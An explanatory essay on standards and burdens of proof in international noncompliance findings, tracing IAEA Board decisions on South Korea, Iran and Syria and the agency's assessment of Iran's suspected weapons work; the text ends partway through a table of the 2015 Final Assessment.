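# Standards of proof in international findings of treaty noncompliance

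## Standards of proof and who applies them

Arms control treaties oblige states to give up certain weapons, and several provide for inspections. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and is overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). When inspectors or rival governments believe that a state has broken its obligations, an international body has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a formal finding of noncompliance. Sanctions, and occasionally war, can follow such a finding. Neither treaty specifies how strong the evidence must be, and the bodies that apply them have acted on very different amounts of it. Drafters of an international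 ban on dangerous AI development will face the same question, because some body would have to decide whether a state had broken the ban.

A standard of proof sets how sure a body must be of a fact before it may declare the fact found. For example, an English or American criminal court convicts a driver only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt that he drove dangerously, while a civil court deciding who pays for the damage asks only which account is more likely. The same evidence can therefore lead to his acquittal and still make him liable for the damage.

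A strict standard of proof reduces the risk of wrongly finding a state in violation, but it increases the risk that a real violation will go unestablished or be established too late to matter. No standard eliminates both risks, though better evidence reduces both.

### The ladder of standards

Lawyers usually arrange the standards as a ladder, from the weakest to the most demanding.

| Standard | What the evidence has to do | Rough probability |
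|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Give a specific reason to look further | Well under 50% |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Convince a prudent person, without excluding every other explanation | Around 50%, perhaps less |
| More likely than not (also "balance of probabilities") | Outweigh the evidence on the other side | Just over 50% |
| Clear and convincing | Make the fact highly probable | About 70–80% |
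| Beyond reasonable doubt | Bring the fact close to certainty | 90% or more |

The figures in the right-hand column are only a guide. The standards are verbal, and judges and inspectors do not normally calculate a probability. Two judges who agree that a case is "clear and convincing" might put quite different figures on it. The figure for "reasonable grounds" is especially doubtful, since a detective can have reasonable grounds to suspect two people of a murder that only one of them can have committed.

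International investigators use the "reasonable grounds" standard more than any other. OPCW (2020), the first report of the team that investigated who had used chemical weapons in Syria, defines it as "a sufficient and reliable body of information" that, consistent with other information, would lead an "ordinarily prudent person" to believe that a party was responsible. The team would name a perpetrator only if the evidence met this standard. In support, the investigators cited a dozen earlier inquiries, from Darfur in 2004 to Syria in 2020. They also described the standard as akin to "reasonable suspicion" and compared it with the test that judges of the International Criminal Court use to issue arrest warrants. The two lowest standards, reasonable suspicion and reasonable grounds, therefore partly overlap. A finding on reasonable grounds carries about the weight of a decision to arrest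 someone, which requires much less proof than a conviction.

A practical reason for not applying a higher standard is that the OPCW team lacked a prosecutor's powers to gather evidence, as commissions of inquiry generally do. Geneva Academy's *Commissions of Inquiry* (2011) says that "beyond reasonable doubt" has no place in such inquiries, which need some flexibility but also findings that can withstand scrutiny.

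Courts usually require more proof, but their wording varies. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has variously asked for "sufficient", "convincing", "conclusive" and "fully conclusive" evidence. Bills (2025) surveyed the Court's practice in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* and found the choice of wording inconsistent and poorly explained, with the judges most cautious where the charge was grave and a state's reputation was at stake. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) treats several of these phrases as different wordings of a few basic standards. That seems right for the highest standard. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic argues in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that "fully conclusive" is in practice indistinguishable from "beyond reasonable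 doubt", a phrase the judges avoided because it belongs to criminal trials.

Because standards of proof differ, a finding made under one does not automatically satisfy another. In November 2026 the Court ruled on The Gambia's claim that Myanmar had committed genocide against its Rohingya minority. Part of the evidence came from a UN fact-finding mission that had used the reasonable-grounds standard. Milanovic recounts that the judges treated the mission's findings with some caution for that reason, though they thought its methods rigorous. They gave considerable weight to the reports of a separate UN body that had collected its evidence with the criminal standard in mind. A government that cites an inspectors' report as proof is often treating what a prudent person could believe as established fact, which the judges declined to do.

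### The burden of proof

A standard of proof is of little use without a burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence falls short of the standard. In international courts, the accuser normally carries this burden. If The Gambia had brought no persuasive evidence, the Court would have had to reject its claim even if Myanmar had not appeared.

Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026), published during the hearings, distinguishes this legal burden from what some scholars call the tactical burden. Once the accuser has presented evidence that looks strong enough, the accused state can attack it, bring its own evidence, offer another explanation, or stay silent and run a higher risk of losing. Myanmar's lawyers complained that this amounted to making their client prove its innocence. The article answers that the legal burden had not shifted. Silence never obliges a court to believe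 the accuser, but it leaves the accuser's evidence as the only evidence before it. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the ICJ also kept these matters apart, addressing the burden of proof, the standard of proof and Myanmar's non-co-operation under separate headings.

Noncompliance is hard to prove when the accused state holds all the evidence and will not share it. The Court met this problem in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, its first judgment on the merits of a dispute. Britain, whose warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, could not investigate on Albanian soil. The judges held that Albania's control of its territory did not by itself shift the burden of proof, but did entitle Britain to rely more freely on inference, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. They concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

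Inspection treaties go further than this and can fairly be said to shift the burden of proof. A state that joins one must admit inspectors, so refusal is itself a breach, and one far easier to prove than a secret weapon. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, under which a state declares its nuclear material and lets the agency check it, is stronger still, because inspectors need not show diversion, the movement of nuclear material from declared peaceful use to weapons or to unknown purposes. Under paragraph 19, the Board of Governors, the 35 states that supervise the agency, may report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. An open question therefore counts against the inspected state, whereas in court it would count against the accuser.

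Without the rule, a state could avoid any finding of noncompliance by refusing inspectors. But governments also refuse inspectors for reasons other than guilt, such as military secrecy, national pride and the wish to keep a neighbour uncertain about their capabilities. Refusal is evidence that a state is hiding something, but much weaker evidence of what it is hiding.

### Four things that a finding combines

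Arguments about whether the evidence is enough often go wrong because people are answering different questions. Any finding involves a fact to be proved, a degree of certainty, a body that decides, and a consequence. Changing any one of these can change whether the same evidence is enough.

In a hypothetical case, a treaty bans nuclear weapons and obliges its members to declare every nuclear site. Inspectors learn of a building that one member never declared. Satellite pictures show lorries emptying it a week before a visit, customs papers record a purchase of vacuum pumps for the address, and swabs from the floor pick up specks of processed uranium. The inspectors can think of three explanations. They put the chance at 45% that the state built a weapon there, 30% that it ran a civilian laboratory it wanted to hide from a rival, and 25% that it stored contaminated equipment from an old research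 programme.

All three explanations imply that the state hid a site it had to declare, so that claim is close to certain. Only one supports the claim that the state built a weapon there, and although it is the most likely of the three, it is more likely false than true. More analysis of the same pictures and swabs will not establish that claim. The inspectors would need evidence that fits weapons work and fits the other two explanations poorly, such as a warhead design or traces of high-explosive tests.

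Inspectors who work on reasonable grounds might report both claims, while a court that asks for clear and convincing evidence would accept only the hidden site. A board of governments could soundly vote that the state was in noncompliance, because failing to declare a site is a breach. But the IAEA's agreements do not define "noncompliance", and the word covers breaches of very different weight. Newspapers may report the vote as if the board had found a bomb, and another government may then bomb the building. The board's finding is almost certainly correct, but only the weapon claim could begin to justify the bombing, and that claim is only 45% likely to be true.

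### Inspectors, voting states, courts and the Security Council

Four kinds of body make or use these findings. Technical secretariats, the permanent staffs of organisations such as the IAEA and the OPCW, visit sites, analyse samples and report. Political organs, such as the IAEA Board of Governors and the OPCW's Executive Council, consist of governments that vote. Courts hear the parties, weigh their evidence and publish reasons. Some judge states and others try individuals. The UN Security Council has fifteen members and can impose sanctions on any state or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such action.

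The OPCW's investigators separated these roles quite strictly. Their task was to establish facts. They left it to the organisation's policy-making organs and the United Nations to decide whether Syria had complied with the convention, and to the courts to decide whether any individual had committed a crime. A team can therefore be confident that a state's air force dropped a particular bomb and still have no authority to declare that the state has broken the treaty.

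Of these bodies, the Security Council is the least bound by evidence. Under the UN Charter, it acts when it determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not require it to find a treaty violation and sets no standard of proof for its decisions. A permanent member can also veto action even when the proof is strong. Rudaw reported that Russia, then Syria's ally, blocked attempts in the Council to order an International Criminal Court investigation in Syria.

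Much of the confusion in public argument comes from treating a political body's vote as an inspectors' conclusion. Inspectors describe what they measured and how, and other specialists can check the work. An ambassador on the IAEA Board votes on instructions from home. The government behind the vote may be almost sure of the facts, half sure but keen to put pressure on the accused state, or privately convinced but unwilling to offend an ally. It does not have to give its reasons, and no rule specifies how sure it must be. The number of votes for a resolution is therefore poor evidence of how likely the violation is.

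In RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, nuclear policy researcher Darya Dolzikova stresses the difference between the IAEA Board's findings and its inspectors' reports. When the Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025, on a divided vote, the inspectors' report had only called some Iranian conduct "contrary to its obligations". She grants that Iran's complaint that the Board acted politically "may technically hold some water", but rejects the same complaint against the inspectors, whose concerns had persisted under several directors general.

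The separation is not perfect. Dolzikova points out that member states fund and staff the secretariat, and that a purely technical assessment can have large political effects. Inspectors who know that a certain phrase will trigger a vote may use or avoid it for that reason. There is still a good argument for leaving the formal finding to governments. They would have to impose the sanctions or carry out any other response, and inspectors whom everyone held responsible for sanctions would probably get less access. The drawback is that the finding with legal and diplomatic force comes from the people with the least obligation to explain how the evidence supports it.

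### That it happened, and who did it

Some findings establish only that a violation took place. Attribution is the further finding of who was responsible. There is seldom much doubt about who is responsible for a secret enrichment plant on a state's own territory. The distinction matters a great deal when a bomb falls in a civil war or a missile is fired from contested territory, where several parties had the means and each blames another.

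Investigators may lack the evidence to say who broke a treaty, or they may lack permission to try. After an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, OPCW inspectors determined that someone had used chlorine, but they had no mandate to say who. Later that year the member states changed the rules to allow attribution, over the objections of Syria and Russia, and the organisation eventually named the Syrian air force, as Al-Monitor (2023) reported. The investigators read "use" in the convention as any use by anyone, which would include rebels releasing a real toxic chemical to blame the government. The original finding therefore contradicted the claim that rebels and emergency workers had faked the scene with dead bodies and fake chlorine cylinders, but it did not show which side had released the chlorine.

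Attribution to a state also raises a legal question that attribution to a pilot or a unit does not. A state can break the Chemical Weapons Convention by using the weapons itself, by helping someone else to use them, or by failing to investigate and punish their use on its territory. Each of these must be proved separately. The ICJ has drawn similar distinctions in genocide cases. According to Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), the Court found in the case between Bosnia and Serbia that genocide had taken place at Srebrenica, but held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish it. The Myanmar judgment was the first in which the Court held a state directly responsible for committing genocide, according to Trapp's *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (2026).

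## South Korea, Iran and Syria before the IAEA Board, 2004 to 2011

Between 2004 and 2011 the IAEA Board judged three states that had hidden nuclear work from its inspectors. South Korea admitted nearly everything, which made its breach the most certain of the three, but the Board made no finding of noncompliance. Iran admitted a good deal, and the Board found it noncompliant after waiting almost two years. Syria admitted nothing, but the Board found it noncompliant, relying largely on inference from a bombed building.

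### The route to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, sets out how a case reaches the Security Council. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, divides the process into five steps. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who heads the secretariat. He passes their report to the Board. The Board then decides whether noncompliance has occurred, calls on the state to remedy it, and reports it to the member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board can take the last three steps together or one at a time.

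The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the procedure as automatic in theory, because the Statute uses "shall" at each step. But the Board has to report only noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred", and Goldschmidt accepts that it may decline to find any, even when the Director General has reported a clear breach. The Statute also sets no deadline for the report. The Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025 and reported it to the Council only in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

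Two other provisions widen the Board's options. Article III.B.4 of the Statute requires the agency to notify the Security Council when its work raises questions within the Council's competence, whether or not a state has broken an agreement. The second provision is the "not able to verify" clause in paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153).

The diplomats who negotiated paragraph 19 did not expect inspectors to be able to prove diversion. According to an American review of the negotiations, cited by Carlson (2022) in *IAEA safeguards*, the paragraph was meant to let the Board act "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". The negotiators also wanted to protect states from trivial accusations. The Board must therefore consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to supply more. A state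 that ignores this opportunity strengthens the case against it.

Neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the model agreement contains the word "noncompliance". As Alvira (2026) points out in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, the IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary*, which has no legal force, defines it as any violation of a safeguards agreement. Carlson prefers to limit it to a "material breach" of a provision essential to the agreement's purpose, arguing that a lesser breach would hardly deserve the Security Council's attention.

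The texts do not set a standard of proof either. In an older IAEA account of the procedure, the Board reports a state once it is satisfied that there is "a case to answer", which sounds closer to the standard for a criminal charge than for a conviction. Carlson takes "more likely than not" to be the usual standard in international fact-finding, and argues that the Board may not infer diversion merely because it does not know what some material was for. But he also reads paragraph 19 as allowing a finding on sufficient suspicion if the state fails to dispel it. If the Board thinks diversion is 30% likely and the state has turned IAEA inspectors away, the case fails the "more likely than not" test but probably passes the suspicion test. The Board did not say which test it was using in any of the three cases.

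### South Korea, 2004

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier. It did so in its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The scientists had produced only 200 milligrams, enriched to about 10% on average, but some of it reached 77%. Power reactors normally use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and weapons designers prefer about 90%.

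Over the following weeks, South Korea acknowledged producing about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal in the 1980s without declaring it. It had already admitted in March that it ran an experiment in 1982 to separate plutonium from irradiated uranium. The irradiated uranium held about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

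South Korea's earlier conduct had been much less open. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, set out the chronology in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). Inspectors had found traces of plutonium in samples from Seoul in 1997 and raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment until 2004. It refused to let them visit the laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003. It admitted them in March 2004 but did not let them take samples, and it still maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material. It had also reported the dissolved uranium assembly to the agency as a discarded one that had never been in a reactor. The government said that scientists had done all this without its knowledge.

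ElBaradei listed four groups of failures to report and said the matter was of "serious concern". On 26 November 2004, the Board agreed on a statement by its chair (IAEA 2004). The members shared ElBaradei's concern, but noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign of continuing experiments, and they welcomed South Korea's cooperation. They adopted no resolution and did not report the matter to the Security Council.

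South Korea had clearly broken its agreement, since it had admitted doing so and the inspectors' measurements broadly matched its account. The Board did not wait for the remaining questions to be resolved. Samples of uranium supposedly from a Korean mine had turned out to be depleted uranium, which does not occur naturally, and the records of the plutonium experiment were missing.

### Iran, 2005 and 2006

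ElBaradei had reported in November 2003 that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear work, "with resultant breaches of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement. According to Goldschmidt, Iran used 1.6 kilograms of uranium gas to test centrifuges and several hundred kilograms of other uranium compounds in undeclared experiments. ElBaradei also wrote that there was so far "no evidence" linking this work to a weapons programme, but the Carnegie Endowment (2003) highlighted his warning that, after so much concealment, it would take time to conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was peaceful.

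The Board did not find Iran noncompliant that November. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had negotiated a deal under which Iran would sign the Additional Protocol and suspend its enrichment work, and Iran confirmed both commitments to the agency on the day ElBaradei's report came out.

By August 2005 Iran had resumed converting uranium into feed material for enrichment, which was part of the work it had suspended. On 24 September the Board adopted the resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2005). It found that Iran's "many failures and breaches", as ElBaradei had detailed them in November 2003, constituted noncompliance. It also acknowledged good progress in correcting the breaches and described the suspension as voluntary and not legally binding. The breaches were well documented, so the finding was sound. But the Board had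 known of them for 22 months, so the evidence cannot explain why it made the finding in 2005 and not in 2003.

The Board also found, under Article III.B.4, that Iran's history of concealment and the resulting "absence of confidence" in its peaceful purposes raised questions for the Security Council. It did not claim that Iran was seeking a weapon, which would have required much more proof, and said it was uncertain of Iran's motives. Questions about possible weapons-related work had come up by then, but the noncompliance finding was not based on them.

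The Board usually decides by consensus, but its vote on Iran was 22 to 1, with Venezuela against and 12 abstentions. Observers quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran feels the heat* attributed India's unexpected vote in favour to its new relationship with the United States. Asked whether he had ever reported noncompliance, ElBaradei answered that he had reported a breach of the obligation to comply, and that it was for the Board to judge whether this was noncompliance. He called reporting Iran to the Security Council a "policy judgement", according to the IAEA's *Transcript of the Director General´s Press Statement on Iran* (2005).

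The Board delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council until 4 February 2006, when it voted 27 to 3 to do so, with 5 abstentions. Russia and China, which had abstained in September, voted in favour. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, winning their support was one of the main reasons the Americans and Europeans had accepted the delay. Both countries could veto any further action by the Council, which imposed sanctions that December.

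Iran has argued that the referral had no legal basis because the inspectors never reported "noncompliance". Goldschmidt rejects this argument, citing the case of Libya. After Libya admitted to a secret weapons programme, ElBaradei used much the same wording as he had for Iran, and in March 2004 the Board found Libya in noncompliance. The Board praised Libya's cooperation and reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Council imposed no penalty, which shows that a finding does not have to lead to sanctions.

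### Syria, 2011

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria cleared and levelled the site, and admitted IAEA inspectors once, in June 2008. They found particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria attributed the particles to the munitions used in the attack, maintained that the building had been a non-nuclear military site, and then refused to discuss the matter further. Much of the remaining evidence came from other governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) describes intelligence from member states, particularly the United States, indicating that the building had been a reactor.

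In November 2010, Director General Yukiya Amano reported that the building at Dair Alzour had features resembling those of a reactor site, but that a non-nuclear purpose "cannot be excluded" (IAEA, 2010). By May 2011 he had concluded that it was "very likely" a reactor and that Syria should have declared it. Inspectors had not returned to the site in between, so the stronger wording did not come from new measurements there. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Amano called the conclusion the agency's "best assessment" based on all the information it had, after Syria had been given "ample time" to cooperate.

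On 9 June 2011 the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in noncompliance and report it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and fewer than half of the 35 members voted in favour. The preamble to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) repeats the agency's conclusion that the building was "very likely" a reactor, but the finding itself states as fact "Syria's undeclared construction of a nuclear reactor". The Security Council took no action.

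The evidence that could settle the question became available only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The new government cooperated, and inspectors had visited three sites linked to Dair Alzour by September 2025. They later excavated the bombed site. In August 2026 Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, told reporters that the work there "validates the long-standing evaluation", according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026).

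The agency's report to member states was just as definite. It could now establish that Syria had failed to declare a reactor under construction, a plant for making fuel and a fuel store, as reported in ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Inspectors also accounted for about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, mostly reactor fuel, according to Murphy (2026). Grossi described the reactor as very efficient at producing material for weapons. That capability makes a weapons purpose much more plausible but does not prove that Syria had decided to build a bomb.

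The agency's "very likely" was therefore correct, and so was the Board's unqualified statement. One correct finding is not enough to show how far to trust the agency's estimates, but it does show that intelligence from interested governments, a few uranium particles and a state's refusal to explain itself can lead to a correct conclusion. The 2011 finding missed the fuel plant and the uranium, which stayed undeclared for another fifteen years in a country that was at war for much of that time.

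### Evidence, cooperation or politics

| | South Korea, 2004 | Iran, 2005–06 | Syria, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a breach | Admission, with supporting measurements | Partial admission and long inspections | Inference, against Syria's denial |
| Director General's wording | Failures to report, a "serious concern" | "Breaches of its obligation to comply" | "Very likely" an undeclared reactor |
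| Cooperation when the Board decided | Active, after years of denial | Partial, with the suspension broken | Almost none since 2008 |
| Decision | No finding | Noncompliance, reported four months later | Noncompliance, reported at once |
| Vote (for, against, abstaining) | None | 22–1–12, then 27–3–5 | 17–6–11 |

The strength of the evidence explains little of the difference between the Board's decisions. The gravity of the suspected breach explains more, since a reactor is a far more direct route to a bomb than a few milligrams of uranium. But gravity does not clearly distinguish South Korea's case from Iran's. Iran had a large enrichment plant under construction and a policy of concealment, but South Korea had enriched uranium to a much higher level and had made more undeclared uranium metal than Iran had used in its experiments.

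The states' cooperation better explains the Board's decisions. Syria refused to cooperate, South Korea eventually did, and Iran cooperated in part but then broke its suspension of enrichment-related work. Carlson's reading of the South Korean and Egyptian cases also fits the outcomes. In early 2005 the Board made no finding of noncompliance against Egypt over undeclared uranium, thorium and laboratory work. Carlson holds that a failure to declare creates a presumption of diversion, which the state can rebut with an innocent explanation such as poor training or weak regulation. He considers these problems evident in both countries. Goldschmidt, who headed the agency's safeguards department when it investigated South Korea, agrees that neither case showed signs of military involvement or a systematic policy of evasion, but still regards both as clear noncompliance.

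Politics also mattered, most visibly in the timing. Goldschmidt gives two political reasons for the South Korean decision: the Board had not yet made a finding on Iran's much graver violations, and South Korea was a party to the talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) describes some American officials as ready to refer South Korea to set a precedent for Iran, while the Europeans wanted to protect their own negotiations with Tehran. In this account, ElBaradei saw no need to write a report that would support a referral. This is a journalist's reconstruction, and ElBaradei may not have had the motive it assigns him. The European deal with Iran is documented, however, and it explains the 22-month delay better than the inspectors' findings do.

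### Fixing the threshold in advance

Goldschmidt proposes that whenever the Director General sends the Board a report on a particular state's safeguards problems, outside the annual review, it should count as a report of noncompliance unless he explicitly states otherwise. Goldschmidt also proposes that the Board go back and find South Korea and Egypt in noncompliance, reporting both "for information purposes only", as it had with Libya.

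He illustrates the rule with Syria. The agency's November 2008 report would have counted as a report of noncompliance under paragraph 19, because Syria was denying inspectors access and information. The Board could then have given Syria 30 days to cooperate, and after that asked for a special inspection, which can cover undeclared sites. Neither step would have required proof that the building was a reactor, and both would have come about two and a half years before the Board acted.

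A rule that gave such reports automatic consequences might lead the secretariat to write fewer of them and leave awkward cases to the annual review, which is not public. Goldschmidt thinks this unlikely, since no inspector would want to have played down what later proved to be a weapons programme. His argument is only partly convincing, because if ElBaradei did shape his South Korean report to avoid a referral, such a rule would have given him more reason to do so.

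Carlson wants the agency and its member states to agree on common definitions. Noncompliance would mean a material breach, including a refusal to cooperate that prevents verification. For undeclared material or activities, the Board would consider the quantity and quality involved, whether they fitted a plausible route to a bomb, and whether there were signs of weapons research. An undeclared enrichment plant would normally be enough to conclude that diversion was the most likely explanation. Governments would then consider similar questions in each case, though they could still reach different answers. The glossary published later in 2022 instead adopted the broader wording, under which South Korea's conduct was plainly noncompliance.

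There is a reasonable case for leaving the Board its discretion. Alvira suggests that its members have avoided defining noncompliance so they can deal with unusually complex cases, and the three here had little in common. A state that discovers old secret work in its own laboratories may also well keep quiet if a referral to the Security Council is certain to follow. Libya's treatment weakens that argument, because the Board reported it and its relations with the West improved. But Libya could expect a reward for giving up an entire weapons programme, and a government with only a few embarrassing experiments to confess has less to gain.

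The Board's discretion lets outsiders read too much into a finding. Alvira notes that Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, a day after the Board's resolution. A definition alone would not prevent this. The Board could do more by stating in each finding which facts it relied on and how sure of them it was. In 2011 it could have based its finding on paragraph 19 and Syria's refusals, which did not have to be inferred from the rubble, and used the words "very likely" only for the reactor.

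## Possible military dimensions of Iran's nuclear programme, 2011 to 2015

The Board's finding against Iran in 2005 rested on undeclared nuclear material and left open whether Iran had worked on a bomb. The IAEA investigated that question, which it called the "possible military dimensions" of Iran's programme, for another ten years. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had done coordinated research relevant to a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, and the Board closed the matter without deciding whether Iran had broken its agreement. Documents that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 suggest that the agency was right about the programme's existence but underestimated how far it had progressed.

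### Twelve areas of suspected work

Amano set out the agency's evidence in an annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), which went to the Board on 8 November. The annex covered twelve areas of work relevant to an implosion bomb, in which explosives compress a core of highly enriched uranium until it sustains a chain reaction.

Four of the areas concerned organisation and materials. The agency had information that the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh ran an undeclared programme, the AMAD Plan, under Iran's defence ministry. People linked to it tried to buy equipment such as high-speed switches and cameras, which have civilian uses but also help in developing a bomb. They also worked on obtaining uranium outside the declared programme. Iran had also received a document on making uranium metal hemispheres from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul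 Qadeer Khan. Iran admitted having the document but said it had never asked for it.

Another five areas concerned the device itself. The agency described work on fast detonators, a system for setting off an explosive shell at many points at once, computer models of a bomb, and a neutron initiator, the small source that starts the chain reaction. It also described "hydrodynamic" experiments, in which explosives compress a harmless stand-in for the core. The last three areas were preparations for a nuclear test, work to fit a spherical payload into the Shahab-3 missile, and a firing system that could set off the payload above its target.

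The agency said that this work formed a "structured programme" until late 2003, when senior officials ordered a halt, and that some of it "may still be ongoing". It had less evidence for the later years and acknowledged that it understood them less well. It did not claim that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and it said that some of the work had civilian applications.

The missile work was the hardest to explain innocently. Experts from states that had not supplied the missile documents helped the agency compare the design with other possible payloads, including chemical weapons and a satellite. They ruled out every payload that might explode in the air except a nuclear warhead. At a meeting in May 2008, Iran agreed that the information, if true, would amount to a nuclear weapons programme. The dispute over the missile work was therefore almost entirely about whether the documents were genuine.

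### "Overall, credible"

Most of what the agency knew about the AMAD Plan came from the "alleged studies" documentation, more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. The agency had learned of this documentation in 2005 from a single member state. Kile, in *Iran and nuclear proliferation concerns*, reports that an American intelligence agency supplied it and that it came from an Iranian defector's laptop.

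More than ten states provided further information, including financial records, details of purchases and accounts of foreign travel by people said to be involved. The agency itself studied satellite images and Iranian scientific papers, interviewed a member of the Khan network, and met Vyacheslav Danilenko, an explosives expert and veteran of the Soviet weapons programme who had worked in Iran from about 1996. Danilenko has said that his work there was making tiny industrial diamonds with explosives.

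The IAEA judged this information to be "overall, credible" because it was consistent in its technical content, in the people and organisations named, and in its dates. For example, a member state reported that Iran had tested a hemispherical explosive charge in 2003, and the charge's dimensions fitted the payload in the missile documents. The agency also gave weight to the everyday correspondence among the papers, which appeared to come from a real programme. It had questioned the state that supplied the papers about its forensic checks and its sources.

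Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if the sources are independent. If three governments each have a one-in-five chance of passing on the same false report, and they gathered their information separately, the chance that all three pass it on is below 1%. If two of them copied the third, the chance is 20%. The agency described its sources as independent but did not name the states, so outsiders could not check whether the same state had reported the explosive test and supplied the missile drawings.

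The phrase "overall, credible" also hid differences between the allegations. "Overall" allowed for some items to be wrong, and "credible" is a much weaker claim than "true". The phrase probably comes closest to "reasonable grounds to believe", though the agency did not relate it to any standard of proof. American intelligence agencies had been clearer in 2007, when they stated "high confidence" that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003 and "moderate confidence" that the work had not resumed by mid-2007.

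On 18 November 2011 the Board voted 32 to 2, with one abstention, for a resolution expressing "deep and increasing concern". The resolution contained no finding of noncompliance and no request for new penalties. According to Kile, Russia and China had reportedly ruled out measures that would isolate Iran further.

### The argument over forgery

Iran had already called the documents forgeries in a 117-page reply in 2008. It confirmed some of the names, places and organisations in them, but pointed to flaws in their form and argued that anyone could have manipulated electronic files. The agency answered that documentation so large and complex was "not likely" to be a forgery.

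The journalist Gareth Porter made the fullest case for forgery, listing eight signs of fraud in one article. The missile drawings showed the nose of the original Shahab-3, but Iran tested a missile with a differently shaped nose in August 2004. By his sources' timetable, Iran must have begun that redesign by 2002. The earliest warhead papers date from March 2003, so Porter infers that outsiders made the drawings without knowing about the new missile. Olli Heinonen, who headed the agency's safeguards department from 2005 to 2010, told him that Fakhrizadeh's group had worked apart from the regular missile programme. Porter finds this implausible because another document in the collection shows Fakhrizadeh asking a missile manufacturer for data.

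Porter also objects that the documents assign "Project 5/15", a uranium ore plant, to the military programme. Iran showed the agency that its civilian nuclear organisation had approved the plant under that number in August 1999, well before the military programme supposedly began. The agency's copies also had no official stamps or security markings. A senior agency official told Porter that the missing markings were not a "killer argument", since intelligence services remove them to protect their sources. Heinonen would not tell Porter whether the agency had asked to see the originals.

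There were doubts inside the agency too. An article carried by TRANSCEND quotes ElBaradei as speaking in October 2009 of a "major question of authenticity". Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, complained after the 2011 report that nobody had established where the documents came from. In an earlier case, the agency quickly determined that documents about uranium from Niger, which the United States had cited against Iraq, were fakes.

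Porter exposed weaknesses in the evidence, but his conclusion that the documents "cannot possibly be authentic" goes much too far. Engineers often work on an older design while colleagues develop its replacement, and a military programme that took over a civilian project might well keep its number. The missing markings are compatible with both forgery and ordinary espionage. Porter argues more convincingly that Heinonen's department expected Iran to prove the documents false, when those who supplied them should have had to prove them genuine. The agency could reasonably ask Iran for an explanation, since the Security Council had ordered Iran to cooperate. But a state can hardly explain a document it did not write, so the demand was fair only to the extent that the agency had good independent reasons to trust the documents.

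In October 2015, inspectors visited two workshops described in the documents and found that their features and capabilities matched the descriptions. This was some independent evidence that the documents were genuine, but not proof, because a well-informed forger could have described real workshops.

### The wording of the Final Assessment

On 14 July 2015, the day Iran and six powers concluded their nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a "Road-map" for resolving the outstanding issues by the end of the year. Iran gave written explanations in August, the agency replied with questions, and experts met in Tehran. Amano's conclusions appeared on 2 December in the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

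| Area | The agency's conclusion in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Organisation | "Assesses" that a structure suitable for coordinating weapons-relevant work existed before the end of 2003 |
| Procurement | No additional information since 2011 |
| Nuclear material | "Has not found indications" of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had belatedly declared |
| Uranium components | "No indications" of work directly traceable to the Khan network's documents |
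| Detonators | Characteristics "relevant to a nuclear explosive device", with growing civilian and conventional military uses |
| Multipoint initiation | Characteristics relevant to a nuclear device and to a few other applications |
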